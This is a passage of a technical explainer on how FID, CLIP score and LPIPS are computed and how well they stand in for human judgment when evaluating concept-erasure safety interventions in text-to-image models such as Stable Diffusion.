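# FID, CLIP score and LPIPS as proxies for human judgment in safety evaluation of image generators

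## What do FID, CLIP score and LPIPS compute, and what does a safety evaluation ask of them?

FID, CLIP score and LPIPS are automatic scores for images. FID compares two sets of images, CLIP score compares an image with a text, and LPIPS compares two images. Computer vision researchers devised them for other purposes, but people who try to make image generators safer now use them, especially FID and CLIP score, to show that a model still works after they have changed it.

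The generators are text-to-image models, which produce an image from a written prompt. Much of the safety research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model. Kim and Qi (2025) describe its three parts in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors of numbers. A denoising network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, while the vectors steer the result toward the prompt. A decoder then turns the denoised result into pixels. Developers train these models on captioned images from the web, so they can also reproduce the explicit pictures, private material and copyrighted artistic styles found there.

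A safety intervention is any change to a model, or to how it samples images, that aims to stop it from producing unwanted images. Concept erasure, a much-studied kind, removes a model's ability to depict one concept, such as nudity or Van Gogh's style. Some methods fine-tune the model until a prompt for the unwanted concept has the same effect as a neutral prompt, so that "Van Gogh" behaves like "artist". Others compute new weights directly by solving a least-squares problem. A third group leaves the weights unchanged and, at generation time, steers the denoising away from the concept or edits the prompt. The base model is the model before the intervention.

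### The two-part test

An intervention can fail because the model still produces the unwanted images, or because it has become worse at generating other images. The usual evaluation tests for each separately.

For the first part, researchers give the model risky prompts and run the generated images through a detector, a classifier that flags an image as unsafe or as containing a given concept. They report the flag rate, which is the share of images flagged. The usual detector for nudity is NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts. A common source of prompts is I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users, and many studies add adversarial prompts that attackers optimized to bring the erased concept back.

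Many papers call the flag rate the attack success rate. Kim and Qi call it the erasure success rate, which is confusing because their formula counts the images in which a classifier still finds the concept, so a lower value means a more successful erasure. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 13 methods, instead uses the relative reduction in flagged images, which it calls the "erasure proportion". If the detector flags 200 images from the base model and 50 after the intervention, the erasure proportion is 75%.

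The second part uses benign (harmless) prompts, often captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. It measures how much utility the model has kept, meaning the quality of its images and how well they follow their prompts. FID usually serves as the proxy for image quality and CLIP score as the proxy for prompt adherence.

*TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical result for the erasure method it introduces, also called TRCE. On 931 I2P prompts tagged as sexual, NudeNet flagged 34.69% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.29% after the intervention. On COCO captions, the CLIP score went from 30.97 to 30.71, and the FID was 12.08. A reader would naturally conclude that the method removed the nudity and left the rest of the model intact. The CLIP score and FID are the only evidence here that the rest of the model is intact.

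Measuring utility is an important half of a safety evaluation because the flag rate alone is easy to lower. A model that answered every prompt with gray noise would have a flag rate of about zero. Most published work uses FID and CLIP score to rule out such a model. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tabulates how the papers behind twelve safety methods measured utility. Eleven of the twelve reported FID, eleven reported CLIP score, and ten reported both. Nine used COCO. Only one, the paper on Safe Latent Diffusion, included a human study. The entry for a method called STEREO oddly lists unsafe I2P prompts as the material for measuring utility. Yousaf and colleagues compiled the table to support a criticism of these scores, and it is not a systematic sample of the literature, but the twelve include many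 of the methods that other papers use as baselines.

FID, CLIP score and LPIPS are proxies, measurable quantities that researchers use in place of the thing they care about. Researchers use FID, for example, because they want images that people find realistic, and asking people is slow and expensive. A proxy can work well for years and then stop working once people optimize for it. A developer who tries twenty settings of an intervention and keeps the one with the best CLIP score has selected partly for good images and partly for whatever else raises CLIP scores. This loss of a proxy's value as a measure once people use it as a target is called the Goodhart effect. How susceptible each score is to it depends on what the score computes.

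### FID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to evaluate generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators. The best-known automatic measure at the time was the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognizes a definite object in each generated image and many different objects across the whole set. Heusel and colleagues objected that the Inception Score never uses the statistics of real images. They wanted to measure the distance between generated images and real ones.

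The computation begins with two sets of images, the generated ones and a reference set. Each image goes through Inception, a neural network that learned to classify photographs. Near the end of the network, just before it assigns a class, the image has become a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. (A network that turns an image or a text into the numbers a metric compares is an encoder; Inception is the encoder for FID.) The evaluator then summarizes each set by the mean and the covariance of its features and computes

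$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\,(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the mean feature vectors of the reference set and the generated set, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the squared length of their difference. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how much each feature varies within a set and how the features vary together. The power ½ means a matrix square root, and $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula gives the squared Fréchet distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances. Lower is nominally better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

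With a single feature the matrices shrink to ordinary variances, and the formula becomes

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 among generated ones. The difference in means contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The difference in spread contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The FID is 0.29.

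In the small case, the generated images are less varied than the real ones, which adds 0.04 to the FID. If they had been more varied, with a standard deviation of 1.2, that would also have added 0.04, so the score doesn't indicate the direction of a mismatch. It doesn't indicate the kind of mismatch either, because it combines a shift in the average and a loss of variety into one sum. And because FID uses only means and covariances, two sets that agree on both have an FID of zero, however much they differ in other ways.

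FID does not take the prompts into account. If the generated images were shuffled so that a caption about a bus was paired with a picture of a kitchen, the FID would stay the same. A single image has no useful FID, so nobody can use the score to find the images that went wrong. The score also depends on the number of images, because small samples push the estimate upward.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images. They added noise, blurred the images, pasted black rectangles into them, swirled them, and mixed photographs of unrelated objects into a set of celebrity faces. FID rose steadily in every case as they increased the damage. This is good evidence that FID detects gross corruption, but much weaker evidence about the comparison that safety papers need, between a base model and a slightly altered copy of it.

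### The reference set

The meaning of an FID value depends on the reference images, which the formula does not specify. If they are real photographs, FID measures realism only in the sense of closeness to that particular collection. It measures change from the base model when the reference images are that model's own outputs.

Both conventions are in use, and often only a line in a table caption shows which one a paper follows. Yousaf and colleagues compute FID against real images, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself has a score, 17.23. Chen, Guo and colleagues compute it against images that the same base model generated from COCO captions, so their table gives no score for the base model. The erasure method MACE has an FID of 17.44 in that table, the largest departure from the base model among the methods compared. In Yousaf and colleagues' table, a similar value would mean that a method's images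 were about as realistic as those of the unmodified model.

An intervention that happened to make images more like photographs would therefore improve FID measured against real photographs and worsen FID measured against the base model's images. An altered model can score better than the base model on the first measure, and papers sometimes present this as a bonus. The best possible result on the second measure is no change from the base model.

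An FID means little outside its own table, as the values for MACE show. *TRCE* reports 17.44, Yousaf and colleagues report 24.87, and Chen, Chen and colleagues report 51.24. The last two both use real images as the reference, so the reference set explains only part of the spread. The 51.24 is for a version of MACE that was made to erase violence and horror as well as nudity. In *TRCE*, with the reference unchanged, MACE's FID rises from 17.44 when it erases sexual content to 56.33 when it erases seven categories of harmful content.

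The right reference depends on the question. For a safety evaluation, there is a case for measuring change from the base model, because a company that adds a safeguard mostly wants its product to go on as before. But this treats the base model's output as correct, and Fuchi and Takagi (2024) object in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* that this lacks justification. Their example is the Tokyo Tower, which Stable Diffusion draws in the wrong shape even before any concepts are erased, so an altered model that draws it differently might be no worse.

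They would prefer a third reference, a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. It would show how a model behaves when it has never learned the concept, including how that affects neighboring concepts. They did not build one because of the computing required and because the training data of CLIP, whose text encoder Stable Diffusion uses, is not public. George, Murata and colleagues (2026) also call the retrained model the gold standard in *TILDE*, an erasure method with a newer evaluation protocol, and they report a separate measure of distance from it alongside FID. Most studies have no such model and must choose between real photographs and the base model's images. Reporting results against both would be more informative than reporting either alone.

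### CLIP score

Unlike FID, CLIP score takes the prompt into account. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Training moved the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and the vectors of mismatched pairs further apart. The angle between an image's vector and a text's vector is therefore a rough measure of whether the two match.

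Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric. They were evaluating programs that write captions for photographs, and wanted to do so without collecting human captions to compare against. Safety researchers run the same computation the other way round: the text is now given, and the image is on trial. For a text with vector $c$ and an image with vector $v$,

$$\mathrm{CLIPScore}(c, v) = w \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

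The cosine, $\cos(c, v)$, is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum replaces any negative cosine with 0. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine, and their values ran from about 0 to about 0.4. The factor $w$ is 2.5 and is only for presentation, as it spreads the scores over a range from 0 to 1. The score for a test set is the average over its pairs.

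Papers use the name "CLIP score" for values on three different scales. The original definition multiplies the cosine by 2.5, so a cosine of 0.265 gives a score of about 0.66. Most erasure papers multiply by 100 instead, which turns the same cosine into 26.5, the score Yousaf and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Fuchi and Takagi report the cosine itself, so a similar result in their paper is 0.256.

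Rescaling is harmless once the reader knows about it, but a difference in encoder is harder to undo. CLIP comes in several sizes, each with its own typical range of cosines. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, which shrinks an image to 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into a seven-by-seven grid of patches, and they recommended putting "A photo depicts" before the text. Not all later papers do the same. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions, *TRCE* reports a score of 30.97, while Yousaf and colleagues report 26.5. The most likely reason is that they used different encoders, though they also sampled their images differently. The gap of about 4.5 points is larger than the drop Yousaf and colleagues found for any of the eight earlier safety methods they tested, so a CLIP score from one paper can't serve as a baseline for another.

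The narrow range also affects how to read small differences. Almost all scores fall between 0 and 40 on the hundred-point scale, and one point is a change of 0.01 in the average cosine. If an intervention lowered the cosine by 0.10 on one prompt in ten, a serious failure on those prompts, and left the rest unchanged, the reported score would fall by only one point. A slight, harmless shift in every image could produce the same drop, so the average alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

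### One score, two directions

A high CLIP score is desirable on benign prompts, but when the prompt names the erased concept, many papers treat a lower score as a sign of better erasure, because the image matches the concept less. Fuchi and Takagi erased the Eiffel Tower from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with their own method and three earlier ones, ESD, UCE and SPM. They then measured the CLIP score for the tower, where lower is better, and for two other structures, where higher is better.

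| Prompted structure | Base model | ESD | UCE | SPM | Fuchi and Takagi's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower (erased) | 0.256 | 0.111 | 0.213 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| Tokyo Tower | 0.283 | 0.177 | 0.241 | 0.277 | 0.262 |
| Triumphal arch | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.283 | 0.281 |

For ESD, the score on "Eiffel Tower" falls from 0.256 to 0.111, which is usually read as the best erasure in the table. The score on "Tokyo Tower" falls from 0.283 to 0.177, which is read as the worst damage. Both drops are calculated the same way, and they are judged differently only because the evaluator decided that the model should lose "Eiffel Tower" and keep "Tokyo Tower".

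That much is legitimate, since the goals are opposite, but a low score on the erased concept does not show how thoroughly a method removed it. Fuchi and Takagi looked at the pictures and found that the Eiffel Tower had disappeared under all four methods. ESD had replaced it with something unrelated to the prompt. UCE, which needs a replacement concept and was given "Paris", produced views of the city, and Fuchi and Takagi's own method produced other towers. The differences between the scores, which range from 0.111 to 0.213, therefore reflect how far each substitute is from the words "Eiffel Tower", and a method that ignores the prompt altogether gets the best (lowest) score. Fuchi and Takagi have an interest in making this point, because their own method scores 0.212, but UCE's results also support it, since its views of Paris have nearly twice ESD's score even though they don't show the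 tower either.

In a newer protocol, George and colleagues also compute a CLIP score on prompts that name the erased concept, but they count a high score as good because such prompts usually name other things too. A request for Pikachu on a park bench should still produce a park bench, and a separate model that answers yes-or-no questions about the image can check whether Pikachu is gone. Measuring the two separately is more sensible, but it means that two papers can report the same quantity on the same kind of prompt and draw opposite conclusions from it. Readers therefore need the arrow beside the column heading to interpret the scores.

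### LPIPS

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two images, and a lower score means they are more alike. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because comparing images pixel by pixel can miss differences that people see. Blurring a photograph, for example, changes how it looks a lot but changes its pixel values rather little. LPIPS instead compares the internal activations of an image classifier as it processes each image.

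Both images go through the same network, and the evaluator records the activations at several depths. With VGG16, a common choice, there are five such layers, as *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on detecting generated images, explains. Early layers respond to edges and colors, later ones to larger shapes and parts of objects. At each layer the activations form a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of values, one per channel, where a channel is one of the patterns that the layer responds to. The full formula, which the survey *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives in a different notation, is

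$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, x_0) = \sum_l D_l, \qquad D_l = \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{p=1}^{N_l} \left\lVert w_l \odot \left(a_{l,p} - b_{l,p}\right) \right\rVert^2$$

The two images are $x$ and $x_0$, and $D_l$ is the average difference between them at layer $l$, whose grid has $N_l$ positions. At position $p$, $a_{l,p}$ is the vector of channel values for $x$, scaled to unit length, and $b_{l,p}$ is the same for $x_0$. The vector $w_l$ holds one weight per channel, and $\odot$ means multiplying channel by channel. Dividing by $N_l$ turns the sum over positions into an average.

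Suppose one layer has a grid of four positions and two channels, with weights 1 and 0.5. At the first position, one image has the values (0.6, 0.8) and the other has (0.8, 0.6). The differences are −0.2 and 0.2, multiplying them by the weights gives −0.2 and 0.1, and the squares add up to 0.05. If the images agree at the other three positions, the layer's average is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. LPIPS is the sum of these averages over all layers.

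The "learned" in the name refers to the weights. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) describes them as the perceptual importance of each channel. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to human judgments. They showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. They chose small patches to keep people's attention on low-level similarity rather than the picture's subject. The network had already been trained on classification and needed only this light adjustment. Because each network has its own layers and weights, an LPIPS value from VGG16 is not comparable with one from another network.

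In safety work, LPIPS is used mainly when the unwanted concept is an artist's style. Researchers generate one image with the base model and another with the altered model, using the same prompt and the same random starting noise, and measure the distance between them. A large distance counts as success for the erased artist and as damage for any other artist. Fuchi and Takagi extend their objection about CLIP score to this practice, and it applies directly. If the prompt asks for a lake in the style of Monet, the distance will be large if the altered model paints the same lake in a plainer manner, which is the desired result, but also if it returns a photograph or noise. A small distance for the other artists is easier to interpret because it shows that little has changed, but like an FID against the base model's images, it uses the base model's version as the standard.

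Some evaluators also use LPIPS to measure image quality on benign prompts. Chen, Chen and colleagues list it with FID as a quality measure in their COCO tests. Across the methods they compared, FID ranged from 17.77 to 51.24, while LPIPS stayed between 0.46 and 0.50. MACE had the worst FID by a wide margin, but its LPIPS of 0.49 was slightly better than that of two methods with an FID of around 33. LPIPS would be expected to vary this little if each generated image was compared with the COCO photograph whose caption served as its prompt. A photograph and an unrelated generated image of "a man riding a wave" differ in the surfer's position, the lighting and the camera angle, so a position-by-position comparison gives a large distance however good the generated image is.

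## Does a lower FID mean images that people find more realistic?

FID correlates only loosely with human judgments of realism. It usually separates very poor generators from good ones, but it often ranks the good ones differently than people do. Some changes that improve individual images also make FID worse.

### Comparisons with human ratings

Two studies from 2023 compared FID with large numbers of human ratings. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested 26 text-to-image models in the HEIM benchmark. At least five crowdworkers rated each image from 1 to 5 on whether it looked like a real photo or an AI-generated one. Real COCO photographs averaged 4.48, and no model scored above 3. The correlation between FID and rated photorealism was 0.59, presumably with the sign reversed so that a positive value means lower FID went with higher ratings.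 If the relation is linear, FID accounts for about a third of the variation in the ratings (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

A correlation across such different models probably makes FID look more reliable than it would be in a safety study. Some of the 26 models were fine-tuned on photographs and others on digital art, and they ranged from 0.4 to 13 billion parameters. A safety study compares a model with a slightly altered copy of itself, where the differences are much smaller. HEIM included Stable Diffusion with Safe Latent Diffusion at four strengths, but one correlation over all 26 models doesn't show whether FID ranked those four correctly.

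Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a larger experiment with 1,036 participants and 41 models. Each participant saw images from one model mixed with an equal number of real ones, and judged whether each was real or fake. Participants practiced on 40 images and then judged 200 test images, with the correct answer shown after every response. The human error rate is the share of the 200 that a participant got wrong. A rate of 0.5 would mean that people were guessing, so a higher rate means the model's images were harder to tell from real ones.

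The models were not text-to-image models. Each had learned from one of four datasets: CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of ten kinds of object), ImageNet (photographs of a thousand kinds), LSUN-Bedroom, and FFHQ (portraits). These are the results for ImageNet, sorted by FID:

| Model | Type | FID (lower is nominally better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | diffusion | 2.80 | 0.286 |
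| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 0.153 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 0.212 |
| LDM | diffusion | 4.29 | 0.309 |
| ADMG-ADMU | diffusion | 4.75 | 0.269 |
| ADMG | diffusion | 5.58 | 0.248 |
| Mask-GIT | transformer | 5.63 | 0.183 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 0.158 |
| RQ-Transformer | transformer | 9.71 | 0.223 |
| ADM | diffusion | 11.84 | 0.266 |
| DiT, stronger guidance | diffusion | 17.24 | 0.330 |

StyleGAN-XL has the second-best FID but fooled people least, while the model with the worst FID fooled them most. Rank correlations range from 1, when FID and people rank the models identically, to −1, when the rankings are exactly opposite. Based on the published figures, the correlation is 0.95 for CIFAR10, 0.42 for FFHQ, −0.15 for ImageNet and −0.17 for LSUN-Bedroom. With only eight to thirteen models per dataset, the last two are indistinguishable from zero.

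Part of the disagreement between FID and human ratings could be legitimate, because FID also responds to lost variety, while people judged one image at a time and could not notice that a model kept producing the same few pictures. Stein and colleagues therefore measured diversity separately and found that it didn't explain the disagreement. For example, GigaGAN's images were less varied than those of most diffusion models, yet its FID was better than all but one of theirs. The researchers concluded that FID is unfair to diffusion models, which include Stable Diffusion.

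That bias matters less in a safety study, because the base model and its altered copy are both diffusion models. The last row of the table is more worrying. It shows the same DiT model as the first row, with only a sampling setting changed. The human error rate rose from 0.286 to 0.330, an increase of about twice the standard error of the difference, which is moderate evidence that people found the images more realistic. Yet FID increased sixfold, and the ratings show no corresponding drop in realism. Lost variety probably does explain much of the increase in FID here, since the images within each class became visibly more alike. A reader who took FID as a measure of realism would have wrongly concluded that the images looked much less realistic to people.

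### The pull of ImageNet classes

One reason for the disagreement is the encoder. Inception learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's categories, and FID uses the features from just before the layer that computes the category scores. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, argue that these features are therefore little more than a list of category scores, and can omit anything that doesn't help distinguish the categories.

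"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" uses heatmaps to show which regions of an image most influence FID when that image is added to a generated set. On portraits, these regions were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no category for a person or a face, so Inception assigns portraits to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard", and the heatmaps highlighted where those objects would be. ImageNet does have several categories for cats, and on pictures of cats the heatmaps matched the animal much better.

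If FID depends this heavily on categories, changing only the mix of categories should be enough to lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried this with StyleGAN2 on five datasets. They counted how many real images Inception assigned to each class, then sampled generated images until each class matched its real count, discarding the surplus. FID fell by 8% to 11%.

A stronger version started from 250,000 generated images. The researchers gave each image a weight, adjusted the weights to minimize FID, and drew 50,000 images using the weights as probabilities. They didn't change the generator or any of the images. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on portraits, and by 42% to 72% across the five datasets. When recomputed with CLIP as the encoder, the distance fell by only 4% to 11%.

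Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the images, although a 60% improvement in FID would normally count as a breakthrough and be obvious to anyone looking at them. Visible defects were about as common in the images with the largest weights as in those with the smallest. They inspected the images themselves, without a panel of raters, but the small change under CLIP supports their finding.

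The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is trained partly on feedback from a network pretrained to classify ImageNet images. On portraits it reaches about the same FID as StyleGAN2, but its faces are more distorted, and an earlier preference study by the projected method's developers also found its images worse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network causes the generator to reproduce the features that Inception detects. Stein and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On LSUN-Bedroom, Projected GAN, which uses the same training method, had an FID of 2.23, and a diffusion model called ADM had 2.20, but the human error rate was 0.142 for Projected GAN and 0.387 for ADM.

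Most safety interventions do not use an ImageNet classifier, so this kind of leak is unlikely to explain their scores. (Training a generator on FID itself exploits the weakness more directly.) FID's lack of a category for human bodies is harder to avoid, because methods that remove nudity change how a model draws them.

### Better images with a worse FID

The guidance setting that changed DiT's results also exists in Stable Diffusion, where it controls how strongly the sampler pushes each image toward its prompt. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) varied this setting and the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Increasing either one raised both FID on COCO and the average ImageReward, a score from a model that learned to predict which images people prefer. Lee and Kim call it a sign reversal when a change that improves individual images makes FID worse.

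They then worked out where the extra distance comes from. FID can be written as the average squared distance that points must travel when the normal distribution fitted to the reference features turns into the one fitted to the generated features by the shortest route. If $T(x)$ is the place where a point $x$ ends up, the part of the travel along a direction $w$ of length 1 is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top (x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

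By Pythagoras's theorem, these parts, taken along any complete set of perpendicular directions, add up to the whole FID. Lee and Kim chose the set that puts as much of the distance as possible into the first few directions, and used CLIP to identify what kinds of images lie at each end.

With 50 denoising steps, the FID against COCO was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 feature directions accounted for 24% of it. This direction runs from cluttered scenes with many objects to simple pictures of a single subject, and the generated images were further toward the simple end than the COCO photographs. They moved further still as the number of steps rose from 15 to 50, and this direction accounted for about two thirds of the resulting increase in FID. COCO consists of busy everyday scenes, so a model that produces cleaner, simpler pictures moves away from it, whether or not people like the pictures better.

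This undermines a common inference in safety papers, that a steady FID means steady image quality. Reducing the number of steps lowers both ImageReward and FID, so a loss of quality can show up as an improvement. If an intervention made images somewhat worse in this way, lowering FID by two points, and also introduced odd colors, raising it by two, FID would not change. Lee and Kim make the same objection to methods that speed up sampling, which researchers tend to accept once FID matches that of the slower version. Conversely, an intervention that only made compositions simpler would look harmful.

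Another reason an unchanged FID against real photographs proves little is that the square root of FID behaves like ordinary distance, so two models equally far from the photographs can be up to twice that far from each other. If a base model and its altered copy both have an FID of 17 against the photographs, the FID between the two models can be anything from 0 to $(2\sqrt{17})^2 = 68$. Using the base model's images as the reference removes this ambiguity, because a very low FID then shows that the means and covariances of the features have barely changed.

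The evidence for sign reversal is limited because ImageReward is itself a proxy, the sweeps used one base model, and Lee and Kim did not test any safety interventions. How often sign reversal hides damage from an intervention is therefore unknown. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a steady FID does not guarantee steady quality, and the DiT result, which comes from human participants, supports the same conclusion.

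### The choice of photographs

Whether FID rises or falls with quality also depends on the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts matched to six datasets, using eight different numbers of denoising steps between 15 and 50. ImageReward scores generally rose with the number of steps. FID fell on two sets of portraits, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but rose on ImageNet and on two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30K. The result for MJHQ-30K was in between.

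Their explanation is that the portrait sets are dense, with image features that lie close together, while the others are spread out. Density, measured by the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbor, accounted for 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to more steps. With a dense reference set, FID mostly followed precision, the share of generated images that fall close to real ones. On COCO, FID was more closely related to recall, the share of real images that have generated ones close by, which can fall even as each generated image gets better.

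Six datasets are few for a statistical explanation, and these don't fit it cleanly. By Lee and Pak's own measure, COCO is slightly denser than MJHQ-30K, yet FID rises more clearly on COCO. The finding that the direction changes with the dataset is better supported than their explanation for it. That finding also held when they replaced Inception with a newer encoder, DINOv2, so a better encoder alone would not solve the problem.

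Lee and Pak recommend dense reference sets such as FFHQ, which contains portraits. Safety researchers can't rely on portraits alone, because they need to know whether a model still serves benign prompts of all kinds. Most of them use COCO, where better images can easily have a worse FID. They could add a portrait set alongside COCO, which would also test whether interventions against nudity damage human faces.

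### Sample size and resizing

Small samples raise FID, most clearly when the generated images come from exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the true FID is zero. The mean and covariance of a finite sample are still slightly off, and because FID cannot be negative, these errors can only increase it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that, for normal distributions, this bias can grow in proportion to $d^2/n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of images. In the simplest case, with identical distributions, independent features of variance 1 and a perfectly known reference, the bias is roughly $d^2/4n$. With 2,048 features, that gives an FID of about 21 for 50,000 images and about 105 for 10,000, though the true value is zero. Real Inception features vary much less, since published FIDs at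 50,000 images can be below 3. But the bias is still roughly inversely proportional to the number of images, so a study with 10,000 images has about five times the bias of one with 50,000.

Sample size also affects the distance between two sets of real images. Stein and colleagues compared the CIFAR10 test photographs with the training photographs, using DINOv2 in place of Inception, and got a distance of 31.07. Correcting for sample size reduced it to 1.03.

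The correction extrapolates to the FID expected with unlimited images. If the bias is proportional to $1/n$, estimates at two sample sizes are enough to remove it. For example, if 3,000 images give an FID of 21 and a separate 6,000 give 18, doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first gives a corrected FID of 2 × 18 − 21 = 15. Stein and colleagues used a more stable version, which fits a line through estimates at fifteen sample sizes. Chen, Li and colleagues developed a refinement that, in their ImageNet tests, was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the older correction was with 50,000. It could be useful to safety researchers who cannot generate 50,000 images for every method they compare.

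When all models in a table are scored on the same number of images, most of the bias may cancel. Stein and colleagues consider this likely and recommend the uncorrected score. But the bias also depends on the model, so it isn't certain to cancel. In the simple case above, the bias is smaller for a generated set with less variety, which slightly favors a model that has lost variety. Chen, Li and colleagues also cite a constructed example in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order.

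Image processing can also change FID. FFHQ's portraits are 1,024 pixels wide, and evaluators often shrink them to 256. Stein and colleagues found that one GAN's FID was 4.30 with one standard resizing filter and 5.30 with another. For the latent diffusion model LDM on the same dataset, they calculated an FID of 8.11, while the original paper had reported 4.98. They wrote to the LDM researchers, got no reply, and never found the cause of the difference.

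Such differences also affect comparisons between papers on Stable Diffusion. Yousaf and colleagues report an FID of 17.23 on COCO for version 1.4, while Lee and Kim report 14.6 for version 1.5. The model version may explain some of the 2.6-point gap, but so may the number of images, the sampling settings and the resizing. If one of the two models had included a safety intervention, readers could easily have mistaken the gap for its effect.

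### When FID is informative

FID has a good record at detecting large failures. On CIFAR10, every model with an FID above 17 had a human error rate of 0.21 or less, and every model with an FID below 5 had a rate of at least 0.33. On FFHQ, the model with by far the worst FID, 34.88, fooled people least. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who criticize FID, still write that large values indicate failed training quite reliably and that FID is dependable for following a training run. In their view, when tuning a model's settings improves its FID, the images usually do get better, but FID is less reliable when the architectures or training methods differ. Part of their evidence is informal and comes from conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models.

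The human ratings suggest, from tiny samples, that FID is more useful within one family of models than across families. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between FID's ordering and people's is −0.15 for all eleven models, but 0.8 for the five diffusion models other than the strongly guided DiT. On LSUN-Bedroom, FID puts the three diffusion models in the same order as people do. A base model and its altered copy are even more closely related than two models from the same family. The exception is again guidance, which is only a setting. Some safety interventions work by changing it, and for those a change in FID is especially hard to interpret.

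None of these studies establishes how much FID must change before people notice a difference in the images, and the evidence suggests that no single threshold exists. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues doubted that people could reliably see a 10% improvement in FID, and then reduced FID by more than 60% without making the difference any easier to see. ADM and Projected GAN differed by 0.03 points on images of bedrooms, yet people could tell one model's images from real photographs far more easily than the other's.

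Researchers can find out which FID gaps are too small to interpret by generating the benign images from the base model several times with different random seeds. The spread of the resulting FIDs shows how much the score varies when the model hasn't changed. If the gap between the base model and the altered one is within that spread, it is no evidence of a difference. A larger gap shows that the images have changed as a set, but not that they look worse. When FID more than triples, as it did when MACE erased seven categories instead of one, researchers should look at the images before calling the model usable.

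## Does a higher CLIP score mean that the image follows the prompt?

A higher CLIP score is only weak evidence that an image follows its prompt. The score usually falls when the main subject is missing, but it often stays about the same when the image has the wrong number of objects, puts them in the wrong places or swaps their colors.

### Validation on captions

The first evidence for CLIP score came from captions written for existing pictures, mostly photographs. Hessel and colleagues compared the score with three collections of human ratings. In one, experts had given about 17,000 ratings to captions for 5,664 photographs, on a scale from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). The Kendall correlation between these ratings and CLIP score was 0.51. This correlation is the share of pairs of rated captions that have the same order by CLIP score and by human rating, minus the share that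 have opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.51 means that the two orders matched for about 76% of pairs.

The correlations for the other two collections were 0.34 and 0.54. All three were higher than those of earlier metrics, even though most of those metrics used four or five human captions per photograph for comparison. Human raters agree with each other more closely. *SPICE* (2016), which introduced one of the earlier metrics, reports a correlation of 0.73 between raters on the expert collection.

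Hessel and colleagues also tested the score on 32,000 pairs of captions that differed in one noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" in place of "bicycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On news captions, the score matched people's preference in only 65% of pairs, because those captions often name people and events that a viewer can't identify from the picture.

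CLIP score is good at detecting a wrong noun in a literal description of a photograph. But image generators make many errors that don't involve a wrong noun. In the HEIM benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that models often drew two objects instead of three, or put one object above another when it should have been below. The best of the 26 models they evaluated passed an object detector's check on only 47.2% of the prompts that tested such skills.

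### Ratings of generated images

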